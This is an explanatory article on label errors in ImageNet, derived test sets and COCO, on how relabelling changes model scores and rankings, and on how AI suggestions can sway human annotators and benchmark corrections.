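Volkov and colleagues released ReImageNet, the most complete review of ImageNet's validation set so far, in August 2026. Seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, went through all 50,000 images. None was an expert in the categories that are hardest to tell apart, but the researchers trained them, checked their work throughout and had a lead annotator for the whole project.

The annotators worked on groups of related categories, with a median of seven per group. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its images and consulted references such as iNaturalist, a site with expert-verified wildlife photographs, then wrote a definition of each category. The annotator then drew a box around every object from ImageNet's list that a viewer would notice at once. A detection model suggested five boxes per image, and OpenCLIP suggested 20 labels. The researchers sometimes gave several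 annotators the same images without telling them, to compare their answers.

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several valid labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid label, different from the original | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, all different from the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| Nothing from ImageNet's list | 1,886 | 3.8% |

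The last three rows add up to 6,036 images, the roughly 12% with wrong labels. For 4,150 of them, the list contains a correct label that the original annotators could have recorded. The list has no correct label for the other 1,886, so they cannot be corrected, and Volkov and colleagues leave them out when they score models. The second and fourth rows together make up the 33.3% of images with several valid labels.

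The 12% error rate would have been higher if the researchers had enforced the official category definitions everywhere. When a category's pictures didn't match its name, they preferred to change the name rather than discard the pictures. For example, one category is officially the ear of a cereal plant, but nearly all its photographs show maize in various forms, so the annotators had to settle on a new definition before they could label it.

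The annotators are going through the images a second time with the final definitions, and Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes to the labels.

### Why the audits disagree

Volkov and colleagues sorted the results of earlier audits into the groups they used for their own. The table gives shares of the images each audit covered. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues published the second audit in 2020.

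| Audit | Images | Original label rejected | Several valid labels | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 9.1% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 2.3% | 18.3% | 2.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 14.8% | 21.6% | 3.2% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 8.3% | 33.3% | 3.8% |

The share of images with several valid labels depends mostly on how thoroughly people looked for objects. Volkov and colleagues attribute the high share they found to their first set of instructions, which asked annotators to label everything visible.

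The share of rejected labels varies even more, from 2.3% to 14.8%. Shankar and colleagues mainly wanted to add missing labels, which may be why they rejected so few. Tsipras and colleagues had non-expert workers choose one label for each object from a short list, so a correct original label counted as wrong when a worker picked the wrong breed of dog.

Some of the earlier corrections were probably mistakes of this kind. Tsipras and colleagues had replaced the original label with a single different one on 1,327 images. GPT-5.4 agreed with the replacement on 29% of these images and with ReImageNet's labels on 58%. ReaL has the same kind of replacement on 3,583 images, where GPT-5.4 agreed with ReaL on 38% and with ReImageNet on 58%. Mistakes don't explain all of the difference, because ReImageNet accepts several answers for some of these images, which makes agreement easier.

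Images left without a label are another source of disagreement. In ReaL, these are the 6.3% of images on which no proposed label got enough support, and some may show a category that the workers couldn't agree on. In ReImageNet, they are the 3.8% that an annotator judged to show none of the listed categories. Adding either figure to the share of rejected labels gives a larger "error rate", but the two sums would measure different things.

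Northcutt and colleagues estimated a 20% label error rate for ImageNet after an expert review. This estimate is the highest only because it includes images with two valid labels. Without those images, the experts found about 9% of the labels wrong, compared with 12% in ReImageNet.

### How much corrected labels changed the scores

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models against the original labels and their own labels, using the 48,114 images that have at least one valid label. The table shows five of the models. The first two are general vision-language models, the third, SigLIP2-g, learned to match images with text, and the last two learned from ImageNet's training labels.

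| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

EVA-02's score barely moved, but this doesn't mean that the wrong labels had no effect on it. The published figures show that it often repeated them:

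- On the 43,964 images whose original label is valid, EVA-02 gave a valid answer 42,570 times. It can't have matched the original label on more of these images than that.
- It matched the original label on about 43,943 images altogether.
- The remaining 1,373 or so matches must come from the 4,150 mislabelled images. EVA-02 therefore repeated the old wrong label on at least 33% of them.

EVA-02 gave a correct answer on 34% of the mislabelled images and matched the wrong label on at least 33%, so the points it gained from wrong labels nearly made up for those it lost. The 33% is a minimum because it assumes that EVA-02 always chose the recorded label on the 15,279 images with several valid labels. It very likely chose another valid label on more than about 24 of them, in which case the wrong labels raised its score.

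Someone who classified all 48,114 images correctly could score at most 91.4% against the original labels, because 8.6% of those labels are wrong. EVA-02 scored 91.33% while misclassifying about one image in twelve.

GPT-5.4 correctly answered 1,831 (44%) of the mislabelled images. These answers were marked wrong under the original labels, so correcting the wrong labels can have raised its score by at most 1,831 of 48,114, or 3.8 percentage points. The gain is smaller if GPT-5.4 ever repeated a wrong label, because that answer was marked right before the correction and wrong after it. The other 1.3 points or more must come from incomplete labels, including cases where the answer names a second object in the picture or uses a near-synonym. Volkov and colleagues treat near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook computer" as the same.

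EVA-02 is still well ahead, but its lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 18.8 to 13.7 points. The corrected labels may favour GPT-5.4 slightly, because in their second pass the annotators saw suggestions from other vision-language models.

### Test sets derived from ImageNet

Some benchmarks reuse ImageNet's validation photographs, so they inherit its wrong labels directly. One example is ImageNet-C, which distorts the pictures to see how well models cope. Other benchmarks apply ImageNet's categories to new pictures, and Volkov and colleagues estimated the errors in six of these:

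- **ImageNet-V2:** new photographs collected by a procedure close to the original one
- **ImageNet-A:** photographs that an earlier model misclassified
- **ImageNet-R:** paintings, toys and other renditions of objects
- **ImageNet-Sketch:** drawings
- **ObjectNet:** household objects in unusual positions and places
- **CounterAnimal:** animals against common and uncommon backgrounds

For each test set, they measured how often the answers shared by GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g contradicted the label, then subtracted the two models' shared error rate on ImageNet, using only the categories in that test set.

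| Test set | Images | Images where the models agree | Shared answer contradicts the label | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Estimated mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 |
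| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 10,444 | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 |

The fourth column is 1.7 to 5.8 times as large as the fifth, and Volkov and colleagues conclude that the derived sets amplify ImageNet's labelling errors. The ratio doesn't show this, because the fifth column is measured against the corrected ImageNet labels and so gives the models' error rate rather than the annotators'. A fair comparison would need to include how often the same models disagree with ImageNet's original labels, which the paper doesn't report.

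The estimates in the last column are more useful, but they assume that the two models share mistakes as often on the new pictures as on ImageNet. That assumption is doubtful for drawings as well as for the hard photographs in ImageNet-A. Among the ImageNet images with one valid label, SigLIP2-g and GPT-5.4 scored 3.8 and 2.3 points lower on toys, drawings and similar renditions than on the whole group. If the models also share more mistakes on such pictures, the estimates for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are too high.

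Incomplete labels also inflate the estimates. The corrected ImageNet labels accept any valid answer, but a derived set with one label per picture does not. If an ImageNet-V2 photograph of a dog on a sofa is labeled "sofa" and both models correctly name the dog's breed, the method counts a label error. But it misses label errors in pictures on which the models disagree, so the estimates could also be too low.

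### Boxes and outlines in COCO

COCO is the standard test for object detection, in which a model has to find every object in a photograph, draw a box or an outline around it and name it. Annotators can make two mistakes here that are impossible in ImageNet: they can overlook an object or draw its edges badly. The usual score, average precision, depends on how many of the model's detections are right and how many of the recorded objects it finds. A detection counts as right if the name matches and the box or outline overlaps the recorded one closely enough, so a model that finds a cup the annotators overlooked is marked wrong. COCO averages the score over ten overlap thresholds, from 50% to 95%.

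*The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets* (Ma, Ushiku and Sagara, 2022) describes how a team of 135 annotators redrew the boxes for five common categories. Singh, Yadav and colleagues corrected the outlines and added missing objects in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024). Penquitt and colleagues published the most thorough re-annotation in 2026, with boxes for all 80 categories in the validation photographs.

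| Re-annotation | Photographs | Recorded objects before | Recorded objects after | Scores of existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 80,067 | 394,620 | 569,309 | Lower |
| Singh and colleagues | 5,000 | 36,781 | 40,689 | Higher for all 50 models |
| Penquitt and colleagues | 5,000 | 36,781 | 51,487 | Lower for all six models |

Singh and colleagues measured separately how more precise outlines and added objects changed the scores of four strong models on COCO. COCO's original annotators had clicked points around each object and joined them with straight lines, so the outlines were coarse and could not have holes, even in the handles of scissors. The researchers redrew the outlines with Segment Anything, a model that traces objects, and checked every one in the validation set by eye. The four models' average score rose from 49.6 to 57.3. Adding objects missing from the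 original labels then lowered it to 55.6.

The corrected outlines also changed the models' ranking. Mask2Former, whose outlines are visibly sharper, scored below a model called ViTDet on the original labels but above it on the corrected ones. Testing against outlines drawn by another model may favour models that draw in a similar way. But in an earlier experiment, human judges also preferred Segment Anything's outlines to ViTDet's, although ViTDet had the higher COCO score.

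The fall in scores that Ma and colleagues found has more to do with the rules for annotators. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector trained on the original labels, scored 0.352 on the original COCO test set and 0.309 on the relabelled one. The team also relabelled 5,000 photographs from Open Images, where the detector's score rose from 0.387 to 0.426. The category "person" had the largest change in score in both tests, falling from 0.516 to 0.376 on COCO and rising from 0.176 to 0.398 on Open Images.

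The team wrote different rules for the two collections. For COCO, annotators had to box as many people as possible, including reflections, people in posters and small parts of bodies. For Open Images, they left out reflections and pictures of people, ignored body parts smaller than a fifth of the body, and were advised to draw at most 15 boxes per category in each photograph. A detector that misses a face on a poster therefore makes a mistake only under the COCO rules.

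Penquitt and colleagues sorted the differences between COCO's original boxes and their own into three kinds. The stricter count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose name had a probability of at least 80%, based on answers from 11 or more people.

| Fault in the original | All objects | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 16,219 (44.1%) | 2,685 (7.3%) |
| Badly placed box | 7,736 (21.0%) | 3,497 (9.5%) |
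| Wrong name | 254 (0.7%) | 98 (0.3%) |

The percentages are relative to the number of original boxes. Five sixths of the missing objects were small or doubtful, such as a distant figure that some people would call a person and others a post. Many were in groups, which COCO's annotators could mark as a single region. An expert review of 600 random photographs found that the original annotations had missed 13.1% of visible objects and the new ones 6.1%. The 13.1% figure is much lower than the table suggests, possibly because the experts accepted some of the group boxes.

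The table shows very few wrong names, but it includes only names on which the old and new annotations differ, so it probably misses objects that have the same wrong name in both. When experts checked a random sample, they judged 3.9% of the original names wrong, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, and 4.4% of the new ones.

Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors, which scored 0.1 to 5.2 points lower on the new COCO boxes than on the originals. They call the rankings largely stable, and on COCO only neighbouring models changed places. RT-DETR, for example, went from 0.7 points ahead of YOLOv8 to 0.6 behind.

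The same study also relabeled KITTI, a collection of street scenes. KITTI's original annotators had marked some areas, often crowded or distant, as regions to ignore, and the new annotators boxed the objects there as well. YOLOv8, which had trained on KITTI's labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7. Grounding DINO, a general detector not trained on them, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. The other five models stayed in the same order, although two were now tied. Much of the change probably comes from counting objects that KITTI's designers had told annotators to ignore.

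Re-annotating COCO's much larger training set by hand is expensive, so some researchers use models instead. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) describes a version of COCO with over 200,000 more small objects, produced without manual relabelling. Singh and colleagues also relied on automatic steps for their training set, which grew from 860,001 to 1,093,027 objects, and checked only the validation set by eye.

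## How test labels are corrected, and what the correction can distort

Once reviewers agree that a recorded answer is wrong, they can replace it, accept several answers, accept a range of values or drop the item. These choices affect scores differently. Scores also depend on who rereads the images and which items they check.

### Replacing, widening or dropping an answer

Replacing the label suits an image with one clear answer, such as a clock that the annotator misread. A model that read the image correctly then gains a point, and one that repeated the annotator's mistake loses one.

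Accepting several answers suits an incomplete label. If the original answer is still accepted, no model can lose a point and nearly every model gains some. Volkov and colleagues measured the gain on the 16,666 ImageNet photographs for which they had recorded several valid labels. The table shows how three models' scores rise, with their answers unchanged, as more of the labelled objects count as right answers.

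| Model | Largest object only | Two largest | Three largest | Any labelled object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.2% | 72.1% | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| SigLIP2-g | 57.5% | 82.0% | 86.1% | 87.7% |
| EVA-02 | 58.8% | 84.7% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

EVA-02's score rose 32 points with the same answers, and its lead over GPT-5.4 grew from 7.6 points to 13.9. Volkov and colleagues warn that scores on their labels are not directly comparable with the single-label scores of the past decade.

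They also built a stricter test that restores the rule of one right answer per picture, by cutting 38,628 sections out of the photographs, each as large as possible while containing only one labelled object. EVA-02 scored 91.4% on whole photographs but 77.8% on these sections, slightly behind SigLIP2-g at 78.9%. These scores can't be compared with the old ones either, because the pictures are different.

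A range of accepted values suits numerical readings, as in the instrument-reading test MeasureBench. Suppose a pressure gauge shows 66, but the key lists 64 and accepts answers within 2 of that. Moving the range to 64–68 fixes the error. Stretching it to 62–68, so that no model loses a point, would reward an answer of 62, which is off by 4.

Dropping an item makes sense when the picture has no right answer, but it can favour the models that do worst on difficult images. Suppose two models each score 90% on 1,000 items, and reviewers drop 50 items as too ambiguous. If the first model got 25 of those right and the second got 40, their new scores are 92.1% and 90.5%. The first model now scores higher because it did worse on the dropped items.

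### Relabelling 625 ImageNet categories

Kisel and colleagues used several of these corrections together in their 2026 study of vision-language models as image classifiers. Their annotators relabelled 31,250 ImageNet validation photographs from 625 categories. The researchers left out most wild animals, which non-experts find hard to identify, but kept the dog breeds. For 2,972 photographs (9.5%), the new labels did not include the original one. Another 1,345 (4.3%) showed nothing from any ImageNet category.

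The researchers then scored five vision-language models and eight image-recognition models on both sets of labels. The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02, the best model, shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. The first two models and the last six kept their ranks. Among the five in between, three versions of SigLIP moved up one or two places, EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth, and a version of DINOv3 that compares each picture with ImageNet's training images fell from fifth to seventh.

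Kisel and colleagues conclude that faulty labels explain much of the apparent weakness of vision-language models at this task. They also report how often each model was right under both sets of labels, so readers can separate the effect of replacing labels from the effect of accepting additional answers.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change from replaced labels | Change from extra accepted answers |
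|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 68.74% | 76.68% | +0.85 | +7.09 |
| GPT-4o | 76.40% | 82.36% | +0.01 | +5.95 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 84.14% | 87.12% | −1.25 | +4.23 |
| EVA-02 | 90.13% | 90.04% | −3.07 | +2.98 |

GPT-4o gained almost nothing on the 2,972 images whose labels were replaced, because it had matched the old label on 38% of them and matched a new one equally often. Its six extra points came from images with several valid labels and from the 1,345 images with no valid label, on which Kisel and colleagues counted every model as correct. EVA-02 matched the old label on about 61% of the 2,972 images and a new one on 28%. Its score barely moved, but the correction changed whether 11.4% of its answers counted as right.

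Counting every prediction on the images without a valid label as correct helps weak models most. Dropping those images would lower EVA-02's score on the new labels from 90.0% to 89.6%, GPT-4o's from 82.4% to 81.6%, and that of the weakest model, PaliGemma 2, from 47.9% to 45.6%. Volkov and colleagues later dropped such images.

The form of the question affected scores more than the labels did. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose among the original label and three random alternatives, 90.7% when the alternatives were easy to confuse with the label, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 categories. Its score on the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when each request contained ten pictures of the same category instead of a mixture, because it tended to give the whole batch one label. If researchers change the question and the labels at the same time,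 they can't tell which change affected the score.

### Who reads the images again

Crowd workers are cheap and quick, but a majority vote among them doesn't remove mistakes that most of them share. Experts make fewer mistakes within their field. Volkov and colleagues cite evidence that one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels for categories that are hard to tell apart. Kisel and colleagues also scored the models on 159 photographs of weasels and their relatives that an expert had relabelled. GPT-4o went from 9.4 points behind EVA-02 on the original labels to 3.8 points ahead on the expert's. But experts are scarce, and an expert on weasels may not be able to label snakes.

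The trained annotators who worked for Volkov and colleagues had to pass a review of practice images before they started, and they could mark an object as "not sure" and return to it later. They still made many mistakes on the hardest images, as Kisel and colleagues had found in a case study of the first relabelling.

In that study, annotators re-examined the 2,972 photographs whose original ImageNet label they had rejected. They saw four sets of labels for each, in random order and without sources: ImageNet's label, their team's own first labels, GPT-4o's answer and SigLIP 2's answer. On about half of these photographs, roughly 1,500, GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the team's labels. The table shows what the annotators decided on these disputed photographs, split by whether the team had first recorded one label or several.

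| Decision | One label at first | Several labels at first |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the team's labels with GPT-4o's | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Combined GPT-4o's with the team's | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept some or all of the team's, without GPT-4o's | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Chose something else | 16.5% | 3.0% |

The annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer in 52.6% of the disputed photographs in the first group and 49.5% in the second. With the revised labels, GPT-4o's accuracy on all 2,972 photographs rose from about 34% to 55%, which would add about two points to its score on the whole set.

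Kisel and colleagues see this as evidence that models can help people find labelling errors, and Volkov and colleagues later recommended pairing trained annotators with anonymised model answers. Some of the changes must be real corrections, since the annotators also rejected many of GPT-4o's answers. But no comparison group re-read the photographs without seeing a model's answer, so there is no way to tell how many changes, if any, were made because GPT-4o's answer looked plausible. Anonymising the answers stops annotators from deferring to an AI, but a ready-made answer could still influence them.

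One experiment suggests that this effect can be very large. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme, some working alone and others seeing GPT-4's suggestions. Five people labelled each quotation, and the majority label was used. GPT-4's answers had an F1 score of 0.47 against the labels from people who worked alone, and the same answers scored 0.79 against the labels from people who saw its suggestions. Choosing a theme is a matter of judgment, so the effect should be much smaller for a clearly photographed clock. Labelling an object whose category is ambiguous is more like choosing a theme.

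Suggestions also make annotators agree with each other. When GPT-4's labels appeared highlighted on the screen, all five annotators accepted 38% of them, compared with 8% when people worked alone. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct if everyone saw the same suggestion.

Reading tasks with a definite answer are less vulnerable, but people still miss errors in them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check values that an AI had supposedly read from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of the misread digits and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that broke the task's rules, such as which emissions to count. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and offering a bonus made no clear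 difference.

Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through than the other half. Annotation software can also make it easier to accept a suggestion than to correct it. In the second pass over ReImageNet, annotators can accept a box suggested by a model with one click, but have to draw any other new box by hand.

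Experts benefit from suggestions and are also misled by them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert whose first estimate had been right switched to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

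These results favour using models to choose which images to recheck, but hiding the models' answers until annotators have recorded their own readings. Annotators can then see the model's answer and decide whether to change theirs. If the benchmark's builders keep both readings, they can count how often annotators changed their minds, and someone who has seen no suggestions can re-read a sample of the changed items. The suggestions should come from a model that the benchmark won't score, since the labels may shift towards that model's answers.

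### Correcting only what one model disputes

Reviewers often look for errors by checking the items where a strong model's answer differs from the key. This finds many errors quickly, but it can favour that model even if every correction is right.

Suppose 60 of a test's 1,000 items are mislabelled, and two models are equally good. Each gets 900 of the 940 correctly labelled items right. Each also gets 30 of the mislabelled items right, but not the same 30, and on the rest it gives a wrong answer that differs from the label. Reviewers check the items the first model was marked wrong on and correct the label wherever that model was right.

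| Answer key | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Corrected only where the first model was right | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| Fully corrected | 93.0% | 93.0% |

The first model gains three points and the second gains none, although both have a true accuracy of 93%. The distortion is larger if each model repeats the annotators' mistakes on the 30 mislabelled items it gets wrong. Both models then score 93.0% on the original key, but the one-sided correction raises the first to 96.0% and lowers the second to 90.0%, because the second loses the points it had received for repeating the wrong labels.

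A model's score can never fall when reviewers change the answer key only in its favour. The corrections in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* started from questions where one system was marked wrong, so they probably favour that system and others that make similar mistakes. The corrections can still be right, but the new version is not a neutral way to compare that system with others.

Reviewers can compare two models fairly by checking and correcting only the labels of items on which the models' answers differ, at most 140 of the 1,000 in this example. When both models give the same answer, they get the same credit whatever the key says, so errors in the remaining labels don't affect the gap between the scores. The scores themselves may still be wrong, because both models may have repeated the same wrong label on items that nobody checked.

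### Private test sets

Outsiders can correct an answer key only if they can see it. The Decoder reports that ClockBench publishes only 10 of its 180 clocks, to keep the rest out of models' training data.

Checking ten clocks gives little information about the other 170. Even if someone chose the ten at random and all ten labels were correct, 45 of the 180 labels (25%) could be wrong, because a random check of ten would find none of those errors about one time in twenty. If outsiders could check 60 random clocks and found no errors, then by the same reasoning at most about seven labels (4%) could be wrong.

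Besides public and private tests, *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists tests whose questions are public but whose answers are not, and tests that only researchers can obtain. With the first kind, outsiders could submit their own readings of the images for scoring. They would learn from the total how many of their readings differ from the key, but not which ones.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five ways a test can become contaminated, and finds that keeping the test set private prevents only one of them. Another arises during a particular test run, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released.

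*Excess Separability* (2026) proposes that builders set aside a random share of the items when they create a test, and give it to researchers who agree not to pass it on. The aim is to detect whether a model has trained on the public items. The arrangement would also suit label audits, which need a random sample. For a private test such as ClockBench, it would let outsiders check the answer key without putting the clocks on the internet.

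### What a benchmark can publish

The most useful thing to publish is each annotator's reading of each image, recorded before any discussion. Anyone can then start by checking the images on which the annotators disagreed. Cazzaniga did this for the test of clocks drawn by image generators, releasing all the images, the raw readings and a script that recalculates every result. A key with one answer per image doesn't show which answers were unanimous and which were settled after a disagreement.

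If annotators worked separately, how often they disagreed shows how hard the images were to read. Benchmark builders should therefore report whether annotators saw a proposed label or a model's answer, because seeing either would make them agree more often.

Agreement between annotators does not measure the error rate of the finished key, since annotators can agree on a wrong answer. Estimating that rate requires an audit of randomly chosen items, published with the number checked, the number found wrong and whether the reviewers could see the recorded answers. For example, if reviewers check 500 random items without seeing the key and find 14 errors, the estimated error rate is 2.8%, whereas a report that 106 entries were corrected does not give an error rate.

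Dating each version of a benchmark's labels lets people tell which labels produced a score. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* has a version number and comes with the original file and the reasons for nearly every change, so readers can dispute those reasons. Volkov and colleagues also invite corrections to their ImageNet labels and expect the labels to keep changing, so a score on them means little without the date of the labels used.

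If a leaderboard stores the models' answers, its maintainers can rescore all of them whenever the answer key changes, without running the models again. Older and newer models then get scores from the same key.
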